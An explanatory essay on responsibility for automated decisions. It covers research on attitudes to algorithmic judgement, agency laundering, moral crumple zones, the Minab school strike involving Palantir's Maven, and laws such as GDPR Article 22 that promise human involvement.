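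Better performance weakened the objection only when people could compare the computer with the doctor. When both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of participants chose the computer to decide about Jason, but 72 percent chose it when its rate was 95 percent. When separate groups rated only the doctor or only the computer, a 95 percent success rate did not make the computer detectably more acceptable. A claimant usually can't make the comparison either, since her letter does not mention how often officials get such claims wrong.

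More recent research on moral advice has had similar results. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), ran four studies with 2,604 people. Participants favoured human advisers even when the AI gave identical advice, according to Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*. They also expected AI to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to accept harm to a few people for a better overall result. So people do attribute a cold style of reasoning to software, even if they do not think it feels anything. The study differs from Bigman and Gray's, however, because it tested advice, which is easier to ignore than a decision.

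### Human-like voices and the question of blame

If people object because software seems mindless, a more human-like design might reassure them. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of the computer that would decide about Jason. Some heard a flat voice say that it had no emotions, and others heard an expressive voice say that it could feel. People rated the expressive computer as more able to feel (1.95 versus 1.14), but they found its making the decision only slightly more acceptable (2.43 versus 2.29), a difference that could easily be chance.

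The researchers suspect that people also found a machine with feelings uncanny, which cancelled out the benefit. A simpler possibility is that the voice convinced few people, since 1.95 is still a low score. Either way, the study gives an agency little reason to expect a warm voice to make people content to let a chatbot refuse their claims.

A human-like design could make people more demanding. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from 136 studies and found a small and declining reluctance to accept AI, which varied with how human-like the system was. They cite research by Vanneste and Puranam in which people who saw AI as an agent were more averse to betrayal and held it to a higher standard of trust. Designers may therefore partly cause people to mistake software for an agent by giving a program a name and a voice.

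The evidence about blame is mixed. Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* reports a warning by Bigman and colleagues that people may blame the wrong party as robots become more autonomous. But *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, a paper in the reference list of *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), reports that people are less angry at software than at humans for the same wrong. People who saw an algorithm as a full agent would presumably be as angry with it as with a human. The weaker anger raises a separate concern if it means that people also blame the institution less.

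People can also blame an algorithm in words while directing their protest at those responsible for it. English pupils did this when they protested about their A-level grades outside the education ministry. The prime minister is a better example of misattribution, because he blamed the algorithm for following his own government's policy.

### Crediting an official with a judgement nobody made

People can also make the reverse error and see human judgement where an official has only passed on a result. In version (d), the claimant receives a signed letter giving reasons. She may believe that the official weighed her case, although the official signed the draft without reading her file.

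An official obviously has a mind, but the claimant needs to know whether the official used it on her claim, which studies of perceived mind do not measure. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor after advice from the computer. The 64 presumably imagined a doctor who would think about the advice, and probably not a doctor like the ones in the insurance lawsuits.

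In the German letter experiment, people rated a decision given without reasons more highly when it carried a signature, although they could not know whether the signer had examined the case. Their inference that someone had examined it was reasonable, because a signature is normally some evidence of that. But an agency can therefore improve its ratings just by adding signatures.

Even a careful official may contribute less to a decision than she appears to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how search engines steer users' attention by ordering their results. A tool that summarises a claimant's file steers the official's attention in a similar way. If the summary omits the month of missing wages, she may never consider that crucial fact, however hard she thinks about the case.

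Wrongly crediting an official with a decision may do more damage than wrongly blaming software, because the claimant believes a person has already considered her case. If she blamed the program, she would at least suspect that something was missing and might ask for a person.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Existing experiments mostly cannot distinguish between the two readings. In the German study, giving a specific reason removed most of the gap between automated and signed letters. The reason may have shown people that the outcome came from a rule, so they stopped blaming the software, or it may have reassured them that the authority had taken the person's circumstances into account.

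A better experiment would use the $4,800 claim and vary two things. The letter would come from an official who checked the earnings, from a program, or from an official who copied the program's result without opening the file. Half the letters would explain that the legislature set the threshold and that named managers chose how to apply it. Researchers would first ask participants to say in their own words what, if anything, had gone wrong and who should put it right.

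If people mistake the program for the decision-maker, naming the legislators and managers should remove most of the gap in ratings between the program and the official who checked. If they think the claimant was owed a person's attention, the gap should remain. Ratings of the official who copied the result test for the reverse error. People who want someone to consider the case should rate her about as low as the program, while people who want any human at all should rate her higher.

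Researchers could also ask how much agency participants see in the program. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) has a suitable scale, on which participants rated from 0 to 100 how far a fictional assistant called Corion could, for example, decide its own goals. If the objection comes from misattributed agency, people who see more agency in the program should object to it more. Bigman and Gray's voice study provides some evidence against this, because participants who thought the computer was more able to feel tended to find its decision more acceptable. But the decision concerned a child's life, and participants could not blame the hospital.

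The experiment would need roughly a thousand people for each letter to reliably detect a gap as small as the one that remained in the German study. Agencies already have some evidence in their complaint files that would be easier to collect. A researcher could count how many people who complained about an automated refusal wanted a different rule, how many wanted someone to correct a fact, and how many accepted that the refusal was correct but still wanted a person to look at it.

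## Who answers for an automated decision

Someone who complains about an automated refusal needs a person who has to reply. If the claimant who is $200 short asks why she got nothing, the clerk may say that the system decided, the manager that a supplier built the system, and the supplier that it coded the rules the agency sent. All three may be right, and she may still not know why she got nothing.

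A person or institution is answerable for a decision if they must give reasons for it to others who have the right to demand them. This is different from having caused the outcome or having to pay for it.

### Causing, answering and paying

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, separate several things that people call responsibility, using a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the lost lives and property.

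The captain had role responsibility because his job was to foresee and avoid dangers to the ship. He had causal responsibility because nobody could explain the wreck without mentioning his drinking. He also had capacity responsibility if he could control his drinking and knew what it might lead to. If he drank because of an extreme anxiety disorder, he still caused the wreck but may have lacked this capacity. Rubel and colleagues hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if all three kinds of responsibility are present.

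They then ask what a responsible person owes to others. They follow the philosophers Angela Smith and Marina Oshana, who say that others can demand that she justify what she did. A person can owe such a justification without being to blame, as a sober captain does when he hits an uncharted rock.

Hart's employer has to pay even if it did nothing wrong, so legal liability can fall on someone with little to explain. Someone can also pay without explaining the decision. A royal commission, rather than the compensation payments, revealed to Australians who had devised Robodebt.

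Suppose a programmer at the benefits agency types $5,500 instead of $5,000 as the minimum earnings, and the program refuses a claimant who earned $5,200. The programmer and the program both helped cause the refusal. The managers have to explain why nobody tested the code, and the state owes the claimant her money. The program cannot explain anything in Smith and Oshana's sense, because it had no intentions. Rubel and colleagues similarly think it makes sense to be impressed by an autopilot that steers a ship through a storm, but not to admire it as one would a captain.

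### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning system does. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can change its own rules while people are using it, so neither its makers nor its users can predict its behaviour.
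3. They therefore lack enough control, and nobody is responsible for the harm it does.

Matthias's examples of the responsibility gap include a lift that adapts to how people use it and leaves an executive stranded, a diagnostic system that wrongly tells many healthy people they have lung cancer, and a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

Rubel and colleagues reply that Matthias looks only at the moment when the toy hits the child. Before that, the manufacturer designed the toy, chose its weight and speed, and sold it as suitable for children. If it did this without testing whether the toy could knock a toddler over, it is to blame. A company that sells a machine whose behavior it cannot predict usually knows this. Deborah Johnson made a similar point about people who release software without being able to foresee what it will do.

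This reply seems right about most cases, but a manufacturer that tested the toy thoroughly before the accident may deserve little or no blame. Matthias could say that this is the gap he meant. But the same thing happens with ordinary toys. Parents still know whom to ask about the accident, and the company can still explain what it tested and why it thought the toy was safe. So there may be a gap in blame even when someone can still answer for the accident. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist.

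Version (c) of the benefit claim is harder to resolve, because a manager may be unable to explain why this claimant scored 0.64. The agency must still justify choosing a model that nobody can explain. It cannot excuse the lack of an explanation by saying the model is too complicated, because a simple comparison of earnings would have worked. That excuse would be better if no simpler method worked.

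### Agency laundering

An institution that cites a responsibility gap may be making an excuse. Rubel and colleagues say that a toy company would be engaged in agency laundering if it claimed it could not have foreseen an injury because machine learning is opaque. "Agency" here means the capacity to act and be responsible for it. A person launders agency by mixing her own choices with a process that looks respectable, much as criminals launder money by mixing it with legitimate income.

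In the paper's first example, which involves no software, the head of a university department wants to abolish a field of study. She has the power to do it alone but wants to avoid a row, so she appoints a committee of people she knows agree with her. When the field's supporters complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

On their definition, someone launders her agency if:

1. she is morally responsible for some area of activity;
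2. she ensures that another process, person or organisation helps cause what happens there;
3. she states or implies that this other party has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. she thereby obscures how much she caused the outcome herself; and
5. as a result, she does not properly account for things she is responsible for.

Ordinary delegation can meet the first three conditions, and perhaps the fourth. The fifth distinguishes it from laundering. A different head of department might also expect a committee to abolish the field, but appoint a full and fair one because she believes colleagues should decide such things together. She only has to explain why she referred the question to them, which she can do honestly. Therefore, an agency that automates a decision is not laundering anything if it says openly what it has handed over and why.

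Rubel and colleagues think the Houston school district laundered its agency. The district was responsible for hiring and dismissing teachers (condition 1). It adopted EVAAS, a system that rates teachers using their pupils' test scores, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss (condition 2). It defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress (condition 3).

However, pupils' progress depends on more than their teacher. The American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that, in most studies, teachers account for 1 to 14 percent of the variation in test scores. By repeating that EVAAS measured progress well, the district obscured its decision to dismiss people over results they mostly did not control (condition 4). It then told them that they were ineffective, which the scores could not show (condition 5). Teachers also had no practical way to check their scores, because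 each score depended on all the others and recalculating one meant recalculating them all.

Washington, D.C., rated its teachers in a similar way with a system called IMPACT. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) reports that the city dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2 percent of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5 percent the following year. Officials set the cutoff and raised it within a year, so a teacher who scored between the old and new cutoffs lost her job because of their choice as well as her score.

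"Laundering" may be a harsh word for what the Houston district did. The head of department knew what her committee would do, but the district may have misunderstood the statistics. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether people can launder their agency by accident, though they think their definition allows it. An honest misunderstanding would make the district less dishonest but leave the teachers no better informed about why they had lost their jobs.

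A contrasting case is that of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its developer warned against using it for sentencing. He gave Loomis a sentence in the maximum range. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons, including Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision. The court told judges not to use the scores to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and it required written warnings about the program's limits.

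Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, because the judge still had to explain the sentence in his own words. They concede that he might have been confabulating, meaning that the score swayed him and he came up with other reasons afterwards. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) are more critical in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, where they say the Loomis judge infamously parroted the algorithm's analysis.

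The court's rule ensures that defendants have a person to question, which Houston's teachers lacked. But a judge may still give reasons that John Tasioulas would call fool's gold, because they are not the ones that led to the decision.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and whoever runs it.

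Ben Wagner describes how people come to "have responsibility but little agency". Their employer may give them too little time or training to decide well, or they may approve so many results that they stop paying attention. A Nevada referee who has three minutes to check a drafted decision would be a plausible example. If she signs a draft that cites the wrong law, her name is on the decision even though she didn't choose the tool or set the time limit.

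An institution can shift responsibility to software, as with Houston's teachers, or to an employee, as in a moral crumple zone. Rubel and colleagues' definition can cover both, because the other party in condition 2 may be a person. An agency comes close to meeting all five conditions if it assigns an official to oversee a program, knows that she cannot really check it, and describes her as a safeguard.

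But not every official who works with software should be excused. A referee who has an hour for each case and signs without reading is solely to blame. Elish's idea applies to the extent that the person lacked the time, information or authority to act differently.

### Experiments on blame

Many legal scholars expect officials to use algorithms to avoid blame. The law professor Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score she ignored, so following it is safer for her. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky offers some evidence that judges respond to this incentive. Albright (2023) found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a bad outcome to fall on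 the recommendation.

Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public would blame such a judge less. Participants read about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise her, and she either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to imprison the driver. Participants rated how much they blamed her, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

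The first study used two representative samples of 923 and 1,842 Americans. A judge who followed the algorithm received slightly more blame than one who decided alone, by about 0.8 points, or 9 percent of the scale. A judge who overruled the algorithm received about 0.5 points more. Participants blamed the algorithm when it gave bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from software.

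These differences are small, and in a second study of 1,423 people they were even smaller and could have been due to chance. Using the algorithm probably neither helped nor hurt the judge much. People's trust in experts mattered more. When the judge overruled the algorithm, those with the most trust blamed her about 33 percent more than those with the least.

The second study also offers a possible reason why following the algorithm did not protect the judge. Some participants thought she had given up her duty to use her own judgement, and they blamed her more for it. One commented that judges "hold the office". According to the researchers, this view accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but that is only about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale.

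The experiment covered only one kind of mistake, because nobody can know whether a defendant who went to prison would have reoffended. It also measured blame for a judge who used an algorithm, not for one who later cited the algorithm as an excuse, and an excuse might make people angrier.

Research on discrimination suggests that institutions have more to gain from automating decisions. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to consider the company legally liable. The researchers attribute this to perceived motive, since people suspect prejudice in a manager who rejects women but not in software that does the same.

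The two sets of results are compatible. The judge remained in charge, and people blamed her for a bad judgement whatever her motives were. In the hiring studies, software had replaced the human, and much of the anger at discrimination depends on believing that somebody intended it. An institution therefore probably gains by blaming software when it is accused of prejudice and no official is visibly in charge, but it gains little when people can see an official whose job was to decide. The women the company rejected lose the same jobs either way, so the weaker outrage benefits the company at their expense.

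Any gain may also be temporary. Ozer and colleagues note that several American jurisdictions have dropped or declined contracts for COMPAS and for PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, as the problems with such software became better known.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, and most of the dead were children. The strike has set off an unusually public dispute about who should answer for a decision that software helped to make.

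The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note about them, but the note was in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

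After a deadly strike on a school in Iran, people initially speculated that artificial intelligence was to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the analysts responsible for the target lists. He argued that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a web search or a comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

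A later account, from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who spoke to Bloomberg, gives software a larger part. Torpey (2026) summarises what they said in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Maven recommended the Minab site for the first day. Some staff expected it to flag out-of-date records, although it is unclear why.

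The officials also described decisions unrelated to software. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir added features that look for such deficiencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies.

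The two accounts can be reconciled. People let the record go out of date, and other people then trusted Maven to catch errors it did not check for. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it to. If so, the military has to explain why its staff expected it to catch those errors, and Palantir has to explain what it told them. The Bloomberg account deserves more weight than the earlier one because its sources took part in the review, but both rely on unnamed sources.

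Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision in the Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Even if he is right, this does not show who is most to blame. An officer who hurriedly approved the target from a record that listed a military base could be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the people who set the pace and cut the staff. Officials quoted by Futurism called the strike "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target. That is correct in the sense that only people can answer for the strike, but it does not identify who is responsible.

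The Pentagon has not laundered its agency in Rubel and colleagues' sense, because it has not publicly blamed Maven. It has mostly declined to comment, and President Trump said in March that Iran itself had hit the school. Egypt Independent reported that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded the release of those findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. The families therefore have no account of the decision from those who made it, more because of secrecy than technology.

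In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission based this finding on the United States' failure to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Outsiders could reach that conclusion without knowing how Maven works, because the duty to check belonged to the state that fired the missiles.

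### Making the software answer

One proposal for closing a responsibility gap is to make AI systems legal persons, as companies are. Pope Leo XIV opposes this, and told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

Christian List argues that AI systems might, under certain conditions, count as responsible agents with limited legal personhood, much as corporations do. He would let institutions use autonomous systems for high-stakes decisions only if engineers had built them to act as moral agents or someone had agreed in advance to accept liability.

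Legal personhood for AI systems would mainly help injured people get compensation. A customer can sue a company without finding out which employee injured her, and she could sue an AI system in the same way if it had insurance. But a court can also summon a company's managers and ask them to explain their reasoning. If the benefits program were a legal person, the agency could tell a claimant who had been refused benefits to take the matter up with the program, and she might win her money without learning why the agency had relied on it.

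List's second option avoids this problem without requiring personhood. An agency that accepts liability before it switches a system on cannot later claim that the system was outside its control. This seems the better choice for current systems. A future system might be able to explain its decisions and answer for them, which would strengthen the case for personhood, but the agency would still have to explain why it had let that system decide.

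## Laws that promise a human, and what the human does

Even if an agency owes a claimant an explanation, she can insist on one only if the law gives her a way to do so. Some laws also promise that a human will make the decision or review it afterwards. How much this helps her depends on what the law counts as human involvement and what the official does with the file.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

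The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count. An institution may still leave such a decision to software in three situations:

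- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and sets out safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When an institution relies on a contract or on consent to justify an automated decision, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore bans some automated decisions and gives people a right to human review of others.

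A benefits agency would usually need a law that authorises automation. Germany's law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions if a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. The program in version (b) could meet the second condition because it compares a claimant's earnings with $5,000, but a program that decided whether someone had good cause to resign could not, because that decision takes judgement.

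An institution cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. An employee who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement (passage quoted in Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019, *Strange Loops*). Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

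The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. But the bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

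The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. So putting an employee at the end of the process does not exempt a decision from Article 22 if she nearly always follows the score.

The judges did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a certain score is surely drawing strongly on it, and one whose staff approve 40 of them is probably not, but many cases could fall between the two. How the ruling applies to an agency that builds its own scoring system is also less clear, since SCHUFA was a company separate from the lender.

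In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such companies must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

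### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

The EU had not amended Article 22 by December 2026, but it may do so soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a lender whose staff could assess applications has a harder time arguing that it needs software to decide alone. Under the proposal, having those staff would not weaken its argument.

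AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban on fully automated decisions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, at first left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and recommended against reopening the article.

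A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, did reopen it. The draft keeps the article as a right, but an explanatory passage still allows a company to automate a contract decision that a human could make.

The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on the whole package on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects that in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament may resist the change, since a draft report published in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

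The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on software. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Something close to the old ban remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so a British agency could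 not escape these duties by having an official sign decisions without reading them.

The United States has no general right of this kind. The Loomis ruling lets Wisconsin judges consult a risk score at sentencing, but they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The score must come with a written warning that, among other things, the program's method is a trade secret and its scores describe groups, not individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

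Some states have narrower rules. Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not use software alone to refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision. The restriction does not cover approvals, so patients do not have to wait for a human to approve what their doctor requested.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules for businesses that use software for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must let people opt out, with some exceptions, including when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A company can therefore choose whether to involve a human before or after the decision. The rules do not bind public agencies, so they would not help someone claiming unemployment benefit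 from the state.

Other attempts have stalled. Colorado passed an act in 2024 that would let people appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible, but legislators postponed its start. In 2025, California's governor vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have restricted automated discipline and dismissal. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in the US Senate the same year, would let customers ask for a human when a company's AI answers the phone.

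### Which demand each law meets

People who want a human may want one to decide, one who can review the decision, or one to talk to. The main legal forms meet these demands unevenly:

| Form of the right | A human who decides | A human who can review | A human to talk to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on software deciding alone | Yes, if the human really decides | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Opt-out | Yes, for people who use it | Not by itself | Not by itself |
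| Review on request | No | Yes, for people who ask | Only if the reviewer hears them |
| Duty to explain | No | No, but it helps people decide whether to ask | No, since a letter is enough |

The third demand gets the least attention. The call-centre bill addresses it directly, but the bill covers customer service, where the employee may have no influence over the decision. Article 22 comes closer to meeting the demand by letting people express their point of view, though an official can satisfy that requirement by reading an email.

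A duty to explain may be the most useful of the four for the claimant who is $200 short, even though it looks like the weakest because it provides no human. A letter that gives her recorded earnings and the threshold lets her check both, and if a month's wages are missing, she knows what to ask for. Without the letter, she would have to request a review without knowing what the reviewer should look for. The other three forms depend on what the human does.

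### Whether the human changes anything

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight in some form. He found that they generally rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people are bad at. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the official who oversees it. Green would require an agency to produce evidence, before it adopts a system, that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then examine that evidence.

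A common worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They compared how far people followed an algorithm's prediction with how far they followed the same prediction from a human expert. Neither the two groups of citizens (605 and 904 people) nor the 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert.

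The participants may still have been poor reviewers who deferred too much to both software and experts. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, their alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

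A newer experiment by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission was less encouraging. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. An official who sees one case at a time has little chance of noticing that a system treats a group badly, because the pattern shows up only across many cases.

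Adding a person can also make decisions less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a human working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to outperform both when the human was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Participants apparently could not tell well enough when to overrule the software.

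Officials do sometimes catch mistakes. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with information from the call and the family's records. To check a decision in the same way, a benefits official would need evidence such as the claimant's payslips, not just the software's summary.

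Working conditions matter at least as much. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three categories by computer, and the category determined what help they could get. Staff at job centres could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Staff said that they lacked time and feared trouble with their superiors, so there is reason to doubt that the figure was low because the system was usually right. The government decided to scrap the system in 2019.

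### How often people ask for a review

There are few figures on reviews of purely automated decisions. The nearest substitute is data from American health insurance, but it mixes refusals by software with refusals by staff. The health policy organisation KFF found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mainly covers older people, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

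Despite the high reversal rate, reviews reversed only about 306,000 refusals, and nobody reviewed the other 2.8 million. People presumably appeal when they have a good case, so a smaller share of the remaining refusals is likely to be wrong. But even if appeals against those refusals had succeeded only a quarter as often, in about 20 percent of cases, reviews would have reversed more than 550,000 of them, well above the number they did reverse.

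On the federal insurance marketplace, KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims in the same year, and insurers reversed 44 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. A right to review can help many of those who use it, but it does very little for people who don't appeal, because a reviewer can correct only the decisions brought to her.

### Apparent and actual human involvement

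All of this assumes that the person affected knows whether a human is involved. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser argue that the appearance of a human can matter separately from the reality. They count a human as involved only if she has some real influence over particular cases, for example by overriding a result or deciding which cases get more attention. Programmers and designers do not count. This gives four possibilities, to which the table adds examples from the benefits agency:

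| | A human influences the case | No human influences the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A human seems to be involved** | An official reads the file, considers the draft and decides | An official signs the draft unread |
| **No human seems to be involved** | A letter describes the process as automatic, but a clerk classified the claimant's wages by hand | A program compares her earnings with $5,000, and the letter says so |

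Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the top right box "skeuomorphic humanity". Designers use "skeuomorph" for a feature kept as decoration after it has lost its function, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. One of the paper's examples is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require a paper one. The driver may think a good argument or enough distress could change the clerk's mind, but the clerk has no power to make an exception.

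They acknowledge that the false appearance of a human can make an unfamiliar system easier to use, and that many people think a person should deliver very bad medical news even if she had no part in the diagnosis. This is a reason to give people a human to talk to, which can be done without pretending that the human made the decision.

The bottom left box is "faux automation", in which people do work that seems to be done by a machine. The expenses app Expensify advertised software that read receipts, but paid workers typed up some of them. Workers in Colombia sent directions every few seconds to delivery robots at Berkeley. In a benefits office, faux automation could mislead a claimant about what went wrong. If a clerk misread her payslip and put her wages in the wrong category, she might spend weeks disputing an algorithm. Faux automation also leads the public to overestimate what software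 can do.

Version (d), in which a language model drafts the refusal and an official signs it, may or may not fall under the top row. If the official signs the draft without reading it, the decision would be solely automated under the European guidelines, and the claimant could have a right to human intervention. But the signature gives her little reason to use that right, and a court would have trouble finding out whether the official had read the file.

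The official in version (a) has more than a decorative role because she can correct an incomplete earnings record, although, like the clerk at the motor vehicle office, she cannot make exceptions to the rule. A claimant who was told this in a letter would know what sort of objection could succeed.

Agencies could make the difference between the two kinds of signature visible by recording whether the official opened the file and what she changed, stating this in the letter, and publishing how often officials depart from the draft. A very low rate would not prove that nobody was reading, as the Polish figures illustrate. The agency could test for that by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many the officials catch.

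### Lobel's case for keeping humans out

In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Lobel (2024) argues that legislators are wrong to be keenest on requiring a human when the stakes are high, because that is when mistakes do the most damage and people most need the better decision-maker, whether human or machine. She objects, for example, to a 2023 New York bill that would have required a human to make the final decision in automated hiring.

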